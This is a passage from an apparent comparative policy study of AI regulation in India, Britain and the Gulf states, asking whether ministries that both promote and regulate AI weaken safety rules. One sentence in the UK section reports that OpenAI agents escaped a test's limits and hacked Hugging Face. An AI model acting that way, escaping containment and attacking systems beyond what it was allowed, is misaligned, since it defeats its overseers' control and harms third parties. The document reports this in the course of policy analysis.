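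Pavan Duggal, a cybersecurity lawyer, objected that nobody faces legal consequences for ignoring the Guidelines, and called for a dedicated law. Urvashi Aneja, director of the research firm Digital Futures Lab, told Murali Krishnan that the Guidelines omitted job losses, psychological and environmental harm, and market concentration. This is a little unfair, since the committee mentioned market concentration as a source of systemic risk and discussed harm to children's mental development. However, it proposed no binding duty on companies to address either.

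### The April 2026 governance group

The committee had proposed a small, permanent group to coordinate AI policy across the government. On 13 April 2026, MeitY created one with a slightly different name, the AI Governance and Economic Group, and a very different membership. MeitY's office memorandum, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), names ten members.

| | Proposed in the Guidelines | Appointed in April 2026 |
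|---|---|---|
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | Minister of Electronics and IT |
| Other seats for MeitY | One for the ministry | Minister of state (vice-chair) and MeitY secretary (convener) |
| Other departments | Home, External Affairs, Science and Technology, Telecommunications | Economic Affairs, Science and Technology, Telecommunications |
| Regulators | Telecoms, competition, data protection, central bank, securities and others | None |
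| Advisory and security bodies | NITI Aayog (the government's policy think tank), the Principal Scientific Adviser's office | NITI Aayog's chief executive, Principal Scientific Adviser, Chief Economic Adviser, a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat |

The minister who heads MeitY, the ministry that runs the mission, now chairs the group that oversees AI governance, and he approved the memorandum that appointed him. MeitY holds three of the group's ten seats. The Guidelines had described their list of members as illustrative, so the ministry broke no rule by changing it. Having a minister as chair also has a practical advantage, because a scientific adviser cannot give orders to departments.

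The Home and External Affairs ministries were proposed as members of the group but were left out. Defence, Education, Health and Labour are not members either. Labour's absence is odd because the group must assess how AI will affect jobs and plan for workers who lose them.

Nadkarni, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, reported that the exclusion of the regulators had raised questions about how comprehensive the new arrangement was. IndiaAI answers in *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group* that the group will align policy across sectors while regulators keep their own roles. The regulators do keep their powers, but their officials, who have the most experience of enforcing rules against companies, have no seat on the group that sets the policy they will have to apply.

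The group has nine terms of reference. One is to issue guidelines so that firms "are held accountable for compliance with local laws", and another is to promote AI innovation and deployment. MeitY took both almost word for word from the Guidelines, so the group would also have been responsible for both accountability and promotion under the scientific adviser. The ministry added a ten-year roadmap for deploying AI, the work on jobs, and a scheme to classify uses of AI as "deploy", "pilot" or "defer".

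MeitY's criteria for the "defer" category are whether data, skills and legal frameworks are ready and whether workers can adjust. They do not include the results of safety tests, and MeitY did not give the group any power to stop a company from deploying a system in that category.

In ThePrint's *India's AI group is a coordination committee* (2026), a retired senior civil servant argued that the group cannot compel a reluctant ministry to act, and he objected to the absence of Defence and Education. He wanted a council under the prime minister, with the existing group as its implementing arm, and he also wanted permanent seats for industry leaders. The council would move the final decision above MeitY, but it would not separate promotion from regulation.

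Industry is already represented on the Technology and Policy Expert Committee, which MeitY formed to advise the group. The MeitY secretary chairs the committee. Its other members are Ravindran and the director of IIT Gandhinagar, along with representatives of three industry bodies, according to Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* (2026). Those bodies are Nasscom, for software companies, the Data Security Council of India, which Nasscom founded, and MAIT, for hardware manufacturers. The Guidelines had suggested including experts in law, public administration and national security alongside the technologists.

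The ministry described the committee as a "carefully selected group of experts" that would turn technical issues into usable advice, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). The committee has three industry representatives, two academics, and no consumer or civil-society group, so it seems a likely place for what von Knebel calls information capture. But its membership shows only who can speak to officials. Showing capture would require a case in which the committee's advice weakened a particular rule.

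### Binding rules for synthetic media

MeitY was much more willing to impose binding rules on companies for AI-generated content. By November 2025 it had proposed mandatory labels on synthetic images and audio. The final rules took effect on 20 February 2026 and require platforms to detect and label synthetic content and to restrict harmful material. Platforms must remove such content within three hours if a court or a competent authority flags it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). The rules exempt routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work.

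India seems to apply its light touch to the safety of models but not to online content. The March 2024 advisory fits this reading, since it followed a chatbot's remark about the prime minister. So does the plan for new regulation in October 2026, when Vaishnaw called deepfakes a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

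The contrast does not show that MeitY is protecting the companies it funds, because a ministry with no promotional role might also have started with deepfakes, for either of two reasons. The Information Technology Act already let the ministry impose duties on platforms, but its application to model developers was unclear. Deepfakes also have visible victims, while the harm from an untested model may be hard to trace.

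Much of the burden of MeitY's content rules falls on large foreign platforms such as Instagram and X, while a duty to test models would also fall on the start-ups in which the mission invests. Capture within government would produce this pattern, but so would a government that cared more about controlling speech than about testing software. Indian press bodies suspect something like this second explanation. Nadkarni reported that in spring 2026 the Editors Guild of India was among those demanding the withdrawal of further draft amendments on grounds of press freedom. Strict content rules are therefore weak evidence that MeitY puts safety before other aims.

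The ministry has not been uniformly strict about content either. Its first draft would have required labels to cover at least 10 per cent of an image, but the final rules required only that they be "prominently visible". The spring amendments would tighten the rules again by requiring labels to stay on screen throughout a video and platforms to embed permanent identifiers that trace content to the system that made it. The identifier requirement could apply to AI tools themselves, so the distinction between regulating content and regulating models is not absolute.

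### The turn towards a law

On 19 December 2025 the government told the upper house of parliament that India did not need a single AI law at that stage. On 23 October 2026 Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warranted one, as EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported. He did not explain what had changed his mind.

The change had begun months earlier, inside the new structure. Two weeks after MeitY created the governance group, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) cited senior officials as saying that the group was expected to push for a single legal framework covering developers of language models and every AI company operating in India. The same group would concentrate funding on a few uses in health, farming and education, with measurable results within 12 to 18 months. In June Vaishnaw said that a new legal framework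 might be necessary, and in July S. Krishnan, the MeitY secretary, told reporters that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) linked the rethink to cyber threats as well as deepfakes.

The group's officials raised the idea of a law almost immediately, even though the group handles both promotion and accountability and sits under the minister responsible for growth. If this structure had decided its policy, the group should have been slow to suggest a law.

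It is less clear what kind of law they have in mind. When Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on 8 October, he said that a law alone could not regulate AI and that India needed a "techno-legal approach". This means building legal requirements into the technology itself, for example through software that automatically marks synthetic images. He added that industry would have to do most of the regulating, according to Business Standard.

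He also announced that the government would choose a panel of approved companies, and that only they could bid for AI projects in central and state departments. He presented this as a way to make the government's own use of AI safe. It could work well, since a company that wants public contracts has good reason to meet the conditions. But it would also let the government decide which companies get the business, and a government that promotes AI could use such a list to favour its own start-ups.

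In the same speech, Vaishnaw announced a tender, already open, for another 10,000 GPUs, 3,000 of them for the government's own use. The consultation paper, promised within a month, was still delayed on 6 December, according to Hindustan Times. Theories of crowding out predict that promotional work will proceed on time while safety work slips. One late paper is not enough evidence to tell whether crowding out caused the delay, because a law is also harder to write than a tender, and drafters who have just seen new dangers may need to start again.

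### India on the levels of obligation

India remains at level 1, voluntary guidance, for the testing and release of general-purpose models. The October announcements do not change this, because a minister's promise of a law imposes no duty.

India is at level 2 for synthetic media, where labels are compulsory, and platforms' duty to detect and restrict harmful content partly resembles level 3. India also has a limited form of level 2 for security. Since 2022 the national cyber emergency agency has required organisations to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. These rules do not require a company to report that its chatbot harmed a patient if nobody attacked the system.

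The government also has a limited form of level 4 power. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets it block online services on grounds such as national security and public order, as it did with TikTok in 2020. It could presumably block an AI service in the same way. But the section does not let the government stop a model merely because the developer failed to test it, and blocking access in India would not make a foreign developer withdraw the model elsewhere.

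### A changing policy under an unchanged structure

MeitY moved from advising against a law to planning one while it kept the mission, the safety institute and the same senior minister, so that arrangement cannot by itself explain the change. The strong claim that a ministry responsible for both promoting AI and overseeing its safety will always resist binding rules therefore fails in India, at least as a claim about what ministers say they want. The events of March 2024 are also evidence against it, because the ministry initially demanded more control than almost any other democracy did.

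In the multitask model, officials respond to rewards as well as to structure, and visible dangers can raise the reward for safety. The model is therefore still consistent with a weaker claim: a ministry responsible for both promoting and regulating AI may move towards regulation, but later or less far than a separate regulator would. India offers no direct test of this claim because it has no separate AI regulator for comparison.

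The text of the consultation paper should be better evidence than its date of whether there is capture within government. A testing duty that applied equally to foreign developers and the mission's own start-ups would count against capture, especially if a body outside MeitY enforced it. An exemption for the companies in which the state holds shares would suggest it. If the paper left most of the work to industry, as Vaishnaw suggested in October, a critic would still need the earlier drafts and the safety institute's advice to tell whether MeitY had overruled its own experts or had never asked them.

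## United Kingdom: case evidence from before and after the 2026 reorganisation

India changed its AI policy while one ministry continued to both promote and regulate AI, whereas Britain reorganised its departments. From February 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promoted the AI industry, decided how to regulate it and ran the institute that tests its models. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments. If combining these roles had kept British rules light, the rules should have become firmer once the roles were separated.

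### One department for growth and safety

DSIT set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and at a summit that month leading developers made a voluntary agreement to let it test their models before release. In 2024 the Commons science committee was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute had been unable to access unreleased models, Computer Weekly reported. Access seems to have improved after that. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior DSIT minister, said in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, still by voluntary arrangement. He was replying to a question about making such tests compulsory.

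A House of Lords committee had already asked in 2024 for stronger governance at DSIT to reduce the risk of "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink", as IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* reported. Inadvertent influence does not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture and is closer to Kwak's cultural capture. The committee also thought the safety debate had focused too much on catastrophe, so it was not only worried about rules becoming too light.

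DSIT's promotional role grew in January 2025, when the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford. Ministers backed its 50 recommendations, which included a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030, "growth zones" where data centres would get planning permission faster, and a unit to support British AI companies. The plan also recommended continued support for the safety institute, so Clifford did not treat testing as an obstacle to growth.

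A month later DSIT renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to carry out cyber attacks or help build weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change narrowed the institute's remit and brought its language closer to that of the new American administration. The institute still studied the most serious risks, including the loss of human control over AI.

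On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. In July 2025 it signed one with OpenAI that covered public services, investment in British data centres and the exchange of technical information with the institute. Neither agreement is legally binding, but through the second DSIT was asking OpenAI for investment, useful software and safety information at the same time. Promotion can help safety in such cases because a company that hopes for government business has a reason to cooperate with the government's testers, but it also gives a department hoping for a data centre a reason to avoid embarrassing the company that might build it.

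### The growth duty and the competition authority

Section 108 of the Deregulation Act 2015 requires dozens of British regulators to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth". In particular, they must consider the importance of taking action only when it is needed and keeping it proportionate. The duty covers the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplaces, and, since 2024, Ofcom, which enforces online safety law.

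Suppose the Health and Safety Executive wants factories to test AI-controlled robots for six months before using them near staff. It must consider what the delay would cost and whether a shorter test would be enough. If it considers both and still requires six months, a court is unlikely to interfere, because the law requires it to consider growth but does not require it to achieve any particular amount. If it never considered growth, a manufacturer could ask a court to quash the decision. Under the official guidance, regulators should not pursue growth at the expense of necessary protections.

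The duty is fairly weak as law, but the Action Plan's proposal for enforcing it could matter more. Clifford recommended that every regulator report each year on how it had enabled AI-driven growth and innovation. Requiring this report without a matching one on harm prevented would shift effort towards promotion, as Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, even in a body whose main job is safety.

Ministers also showed what could happen to a regulator they thought was doing too little for growth. Eight days after the Action Plan came out, the government replaced Marcus Bokkerink, chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, as interim chair. Jonathan Reynolds was business secretary at the time and now holds the post again. The authority polices mergers and monopolies and has no responsibility for AI safety, so this is only indirect evidence.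 Its *formal independence* (its legal freedom from ministers) did not change, but its *actual independence* (how freely it acts in practice) may have. The heads of other regulators would have noticed the replacement.

### The bill that ministers kept putting off

Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The planned bill would have required them to hand over models to the institute for testing, a level 3 requirement on the scale of safety obligations. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported that fear of a backlash from the new American administration had repeatedly delayed the bill. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reported that ministers also delayed it to avoid discouraging investment, particularly by American technology firms.

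The new date was summer 2025, but no bill came then either. Another written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), shows that in April 2026 the government still wanted to regulate nearly all AI according to how people use it, while the institute built up evidence about the risks. That leaves room for the exception the manifesto had promised for a handful of frontier models. In June a peer complained in the Lords that ministers were legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated" over AI safety, partly, the peer said, because they feared impeding growth (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

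Each motive supports a different explanation of the delay. Fear of Washington reflects bargaining power, and a ministry with no promotional role would have felt it too. Reluctance to put off investors is to be expected from a department whose job was to attract them. Neither report ties the delay to a particular company's lobbying, though ministers were meeting AI firms throughout.

### Where DSIT's functions went

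The government set out the break-up of DSIT on 22 July 2026 in a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. It split DSIT's work between the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates government, and two enlarged departments: the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS).

| Function | Home since July 2026 | Basis |
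|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Fact sheet |
| AI strategy | Cabinet Office, with an AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office | Fact sheet |
| AI adoption in the public sector | Cabinet Office | Fact sheet |
| Science, innovation and support for new firms | BIST | Fact sheet |
| Online safety, telecoms, Government Digital Service | DCMS | Fact sheet |
| Sovereign AI Fund, which backs British AI companies | BIST | Not in the fact sheet, but follows from BIST's role in funding innovative firms |
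| Regulation of frontier AI | Cabinet Office | Not in the fact sheet, but ministers' letters and statements since September point there |

Press accounts differ on who is now responsible for regulating AI, and the fact sheet does not make this clear. The best evidence is which minister answers to Parliament on the subject. When a Commons committee asked about the government's approach to AI regulation in September, Narayan (2026) replied as minister for AI at the Cabinet Office. He also made the government's October statement to Parliament on AI risks as a Cabinet Office minister. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, addressed him at both the Cabinet Office and BIST, so he may have a role in both. The Cabinet Office appears to lead on frontier AI, DCMS is responsible for online safety, and the business secretary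 has also said publicly what the government will not do.

The reorganisation falls well short of *structural separation*, which means placing promotion and regulation in organisations with different heads, budgets and lines of accountability. It did separate the people who test models from the people who invest in AI companies. But the Cabinet Office must also speed up the use of AI across the civil service, and the taskforce is meant to unlock AI's potential for growth. If the institute found that a chatbot leaked confidential documents just after the Cabinet Office had given it to every civil servant, the department that employed the testers would also be the customer embarrassed by their finding. The break-up also created no regulator, so promotion has been separated from testing and advice but not from enforcement.

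Being closer to the prime minister may still help the institute. On 29 November 2026 it warned Burnham in a letter that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He read the warning to a committee of MPs the next day and promised to publish the letter, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Under the old arrangement the letter would probably have gone first to a technology secretary with growth targets to meet. But the warning suited Burnham, who wanted to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency, so it is weak evidence that the institute could publish something he disliked.

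Members of Parliament have had trouble questioning the institute directly. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The date the institute then offered fell in a parliamentary recess.

### New powers through a cyber bill

The new structure soon faced its first challenge. In July several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 4 September Onwurah wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough. That month The Guardian reported on a plan for compulsory testing before release, but the plan lapsed. Replying to the business committee on 23 September, Narayan denied having written to cabinet colleagues the previous week about AI regulation. He said that the government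 was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by early October ministers were struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

In September, the government rejected a power to switch off dangerous models. It argued that blocking a model inside Britain would do little if the same system remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This argument is sound for a model that could help someone abroad design a weapon, but much weaker for one that gives British patients dangerous advice, because blocking it in Britain would protect them.

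On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The legislation was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that ministers were considering how operators could identify and report near misses and how the bill could guard against loss of control.

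The government tabled a new clause a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interpreted it far more broadly. On her account, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. The developer of an AI model used by a power company could fall within the bill as a critical supplier.

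Both descriptions may be accurate, because the clause would give ministers powers without saying how they must use them. A cautious minister could ask only for incident reports, while a bolder one could create something close to the testing duty Labour promised in 2024, at least for models used in essential services. Smith's complaint about procedure has some force, because the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments and she expected only one day of real scrutiny. A country that chooses its level of safety openly should not legislate this way, whether the rule is light or strict.

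Another set of amendments to the same bill, from August, would give ministers something like a stop power. On national security grounds, they could order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier, or to disable or remove its products. Martin (2026) reported in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that ministers would not have to name the supplier, so the order could stay partly secret. The amendments were not written for AI, but ministers could presumably use them to remove a model from a hospital or a power station, though the amendments would not keep it off the public's phones.

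### Ten gaps and the case for a regulator

On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, compared this system with what it thought frontier AI required. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee praised the institute and identified ten gaps in the framework around it. Eight of the gaps fit on the scale of safety obligations.

| Level | Gaps the committee found | Position in December 2026 |
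|---|---|---|
| 2: disclosure or reporting | No mandatory incident reporting; too little protection for whistleblowers | Ministers are considering incident and near-miss reporting for essential services |
| 3: testing or risk management | No legal right of access to models; no independent check on safety claims; too few controls on training and internal use; no proof of safety before release; too few safeguards for releases that cannot be undone | October clause could allow required tests, tied to essential services |
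| 4: power to restrict or stop | No power to restrict or halt deployment | "Kill switch" rejected; supplier bans proposed for critical sectors |

The other two gaps are the lack of any definition of acceptable risk and inadequate ways for injured people to get redress.

Britain is therefore at level 1 for the development and release of frontier models. Companies that use AI for particular purposes face stricter rules under data protection, equality and product safety law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called these laws "patchy and confused", with no single body to coordinate them. It also found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems. A hospital may thus be legally responsible for a model it could not examine, while the developer has no duty to show the hospital its test results.

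The business committee's reasoning supports a regulator that is separate from the institute. The committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action by a company when its own assessment of a model differs from the institute's. Someone therefore needs legal powers. But the committee also wanted to protect the institute's existing cooperation and specialist staff, and giving it those powers could threaten both. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had reached the same view in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, which advised against turning the institute into a regulator because that would endanger its status as a trusted technical body. Britain has previously moved regulation away from bodies that promote the industry, in food and in offshore oil.

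The committee cited estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that people would not adopt a technology they did not trust. As with the Indian guidelines, an economic benefit from trust does not show that the same officials can pursue both growth and safety well.

### Would a law cost Britain its access?

Burnham seemed to accept much of the committee's diagnosis. On 30 November he set out four principles: human control, transparency with rapid incident reporting, independent verification, and AI used for good. Six days later Reynolds ruled out a law that would slow or regulate frontier AI. He told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, because a country that legislated alone might lose access to the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access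 to frontier models*). He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

His argument is about British people's and businesses' access to models after release. The best evidence on this is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, which covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of these releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases across both markets to regulation.

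Reynolds is therefore right that rules can keep models out of a country, and Smith uses the 7 per cent figure to make the same point. But the rules responsible were mainly data protection law, especially on training with personal data, rather than safety tests. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. Delays also became rarer, and no publicly released model was delayed in the first five months of 2026. Meta was responsible for a disproportionate share, with about 15 per cent of its releases late or missing in Britain, so the overall figure partly reflects one company's choices.

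The GovAI researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any release, but their data end before August 2026, when regulators gained the power to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models. The data also can't show how developers would respond to a British testing law, because Britain has never had one. They do suggest that companies tolerate a good deal of regulation to sell in a large market. It is unclear whether Britain's market is large enough without the rest of Europe. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, thinks Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in the country.

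Constantin relates a Guardian report that officials had a different fear: if a new regulator were created, the institute could lose its early access to American models before release. This is plausible because a developer that shows the institute a flawed model today risks advice and perhaps an awkward publication. If the institute's findings went to a body that could block the launch, the developer's lawyers might tell its engineers to hand over only what was legally required. A law can require access to a finished model, but it is harder to require the informal help that makes testing useful.

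Yet voluntary access has proved fragile even without a regulator. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release. It reversed that request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan told Parliament the next day that ministers had spent weeks working with the companies and the American government to keep access, and that the institute was now testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The GovAI researchers also think American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to access than European regulation, and note that US export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable and Mythos.

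The American request supports arguments both for and against a British law. Avoiding a law did not protect Britain's access, which weakens the case for avoiding one. But the request also showed that the US government can interrupt that access whenever it likes, and a British minister might sensibly avoid giving it a reason to. Treating the present arrangement as safe seems hard to defend. A right of access in British law would at least give a company a legal duty to cite if its own government told it not to cooperate, though an order from Washington would probably still prevail.

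### Capture, weak bargaining power or prudence

The case for capture by industry is incomplete. Ministers set their own standard of the public interest in Labour's manifesto, and policy moved away from it when the bill disappeared. But Carpenter and Moss would also require evidence that companies' deliberate efforts caused the move, and the reported causes are American pressure and the government's own wish for investment. Burnham told MPs that some people in the leading laboratories, which he had consulted directly, were worried and thought "intervention is needed". Companies can still resist a particular testing duty while welcoming intervention in general. Byrne pointed out in the same exchange that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report.

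Capture within government fits the facts better, but only in part. Concern for investment helped to delay the bill while DSIT both promoted and regulated AI, and a business secretary responsible for growth later rejected compulsory testing. The week before, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for testing before release to become the norm, which was a more demanding position than his. But she may not have meant a legal duty, and Reynolds's stated reason had nothing to do with launch targets. It would be evidence of capture if officials had advised ministers that access was not really at risk, or that the risk was manageable, and ministers had set that advice aside to please investors.

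Weak bargaining power is the explanation that best fits the evidence from both before and after the reorganisation. Fear of an American reaction held back the bill in 2025, when DSIT held all the roles. After DSIT was broken up, fear of losing American models held back a testing duty in December 2026. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and Google DeepMind, though based in London, belongs to an American company. If the dual mandate had been the main cause, breaking up DSIT should have reduced the resistance more than it did.

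The break-up did coincide with more activity. Within five months the government had proposed new powers over AI suppliers and the prime minister had called for rapid incident reporting. This cannot be attributed to the new structure, because the prime minister changed at the same time, the Hugging Face attack happened in the same month, and AI-assisted cyber attacks rose sharply in the autumn. Burnham said organisations had reported more of these attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. In the multitask model, such events raise the reward for safety under any structure. Five months is also a short time to judge a reorganisation.

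Prudence is still a reasonable defence for delaying compulsory testing, the duty that most depends on foreign cooperation, especially if Britain uses its G20 presidency to seek a common rule. But it is a poor reason to delay the other duties, such as requiring British hospitals and energy companies to report AI failures or protecting whistleblowers in the London offices of AI companies, because these carry little risk that a developer would withdraw its models. If ministers adopt those duties and leave compulsory testing to an international agreement, weak bargaining power will explain most of what they have done. If they leave out those duties too, the need for access to American models will not fully explain their decisions.

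## The Gulf states: case evidence where the state owns the AI companies

British ministers feared losing access to AI models that foreign companies own. The rulers of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar have less to fear from their countries' leading AI companies, because they own or control them. These rulers also write the safety rules, so if a state's stake in AI weakens the duties it imposes, the effect should be strongest in the Gulf.

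### The Emirates: federal rules and Abu Dhabi's companies

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates. The federal government makes much of the law that applies to companies, while the biggest AI firms belong to people close to the rulers of Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate.

The UAE's federal government appointed a minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, in 2017. Its strategy for 2031 aims to bring AI into education and public services and to add 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) to the economy, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). In June 2026 the prime minister merged Al Olama's office, the federal digital-government team and the UAE Data Office into the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, and made Al Olama its chairman. The authority must lead the AI strategy and increase the digital economy's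 contribution to national output. It must also set AI standards and make federal bodies comply with them, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority* calls this a dual mandate. The promotional half includes the cabinet's April decision to move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) within two years. The multitask model predicts that such an easily counted target will draw effort away from duties that are harder to measure.

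Data protection was already weak before the merger. The UAE passed a data protection law in 2021, but by June 2026 it had not issued the regulations companies need to apply it. The Data Office, which was meant to supervise the law, never became fully operational. Morgan Lewis thinks the new authority could finally enforce the law, but that AI and digital government might "crowd out" that work at first. The Data Office was a separate body on paper, and its failure suggests that separation achieves little if the regulator has no working staff.

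Abu Dhabi's ruler created the emirate's own AI council, the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, in January 2024. The council has driven AI regulation in the emirate and also leads funding and investment programmes, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *UAE President issues resolution reconstituting Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

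Sheikh Tahnoon also controls G42, the country's leading AI company, in which Microsoft holds a minority stake. He chairs MGX, a state-backed fund that invests in AI. Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's second board meeting of 2026* (2026) reports that MGX helped lead OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, the fund's fifth follow-on investment in the company. G42 is leading the construction of data centres with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster with American partners that include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. By December 2026 a G42 subsidiary had finished the buildings for the first 200 megawatts, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. An Emirati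 regulator that kept an OpenAI model off the market could reduce the value of MGX's stake in OpenAI and leave some of G42's chips idle.

Four of the council's eleven members sit on the boards of both G42 and MGX. The table draws on official notices such as Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*, on Middle East AI News' *Two new members added to Abu Dhabi AI and technology council*, and on a profile of Khaldoon Al Mubarak by MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi AI university whose board of trustees he chairs.

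| Person | Governing side | Owning side |
|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan | Chair of the AI council; deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi; national security adviser | Chair of G42 and of MGX |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Secretary general of the AI council; chair of the agency that advises the president on strategy | Vice-chair of MGX; board of G42; chief executive of Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund |
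| Jassem Al Zaabi | Member of the AI council; chair of Abu Dhabi's finance department | Boards of G42 and MGX; chair of the telecoms group e& |
| Peng Xiao | Member of the AI council | Chief executive of G42; board of MGX |

The council also includes the president of the UAE Accountability Authority, the federal audit body. He may bring some scrutiny to its meetings, but his staff could later have to audit decisions he helped make.

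Formally, the Emirates are closer to structural separation than India is. Al Olama is not listed as a member of the Abu Dhabi council or of either company's board, and his authority reports to the federal cabinet. But to impose an unwelcome duty on G42, he would have to overrule the president's brother, and a minister of state seems unlikely to succeed in that.

### Saudi Arabia: SDAIA and Humain

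Saudi Arabia has one body, the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), that both promotes AI and enforces data protection. A royal decree created SDAIA in 2019 to carry out the national AI strategy, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it, according to InDiplomacy's *SDAIA spearheads Kingdom's rise in global AI governance bodies*. Its National Center for Artificial Intelligence develops AI systems, advises the government and promotes AI education, according to Kangxin's *A general introduction to Artificial Intelligence Law in Saudi Arabia*.

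Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, is a subsidiary of its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. The crown prince, who heads the data regulator, also chairs the fund and launched Humain in May 2025 as its chairman. Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity in the kingdom and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September 2026, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

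SDAIA has nevertheless enforced the data protection law, which became fully enforceable in September 2024. It had announced 48 enforcement decisions by mid-January 2026, according to Clyde & Co's *Enforcement of the Saudi Personal Data Protection Law is live* (2026). Committees within SDAIA made these decisions. Riyadh Daily's *Personal Data Protection Law Committees to Impose Penalties on Confirmed Violations* reported that the committees penalised organisations for collecting, processing or disclosing personal data unlawfully. They also penalised organisations that had failed to appoint a legally required data protection officer, according to a later statement in the newspaper Okaz.

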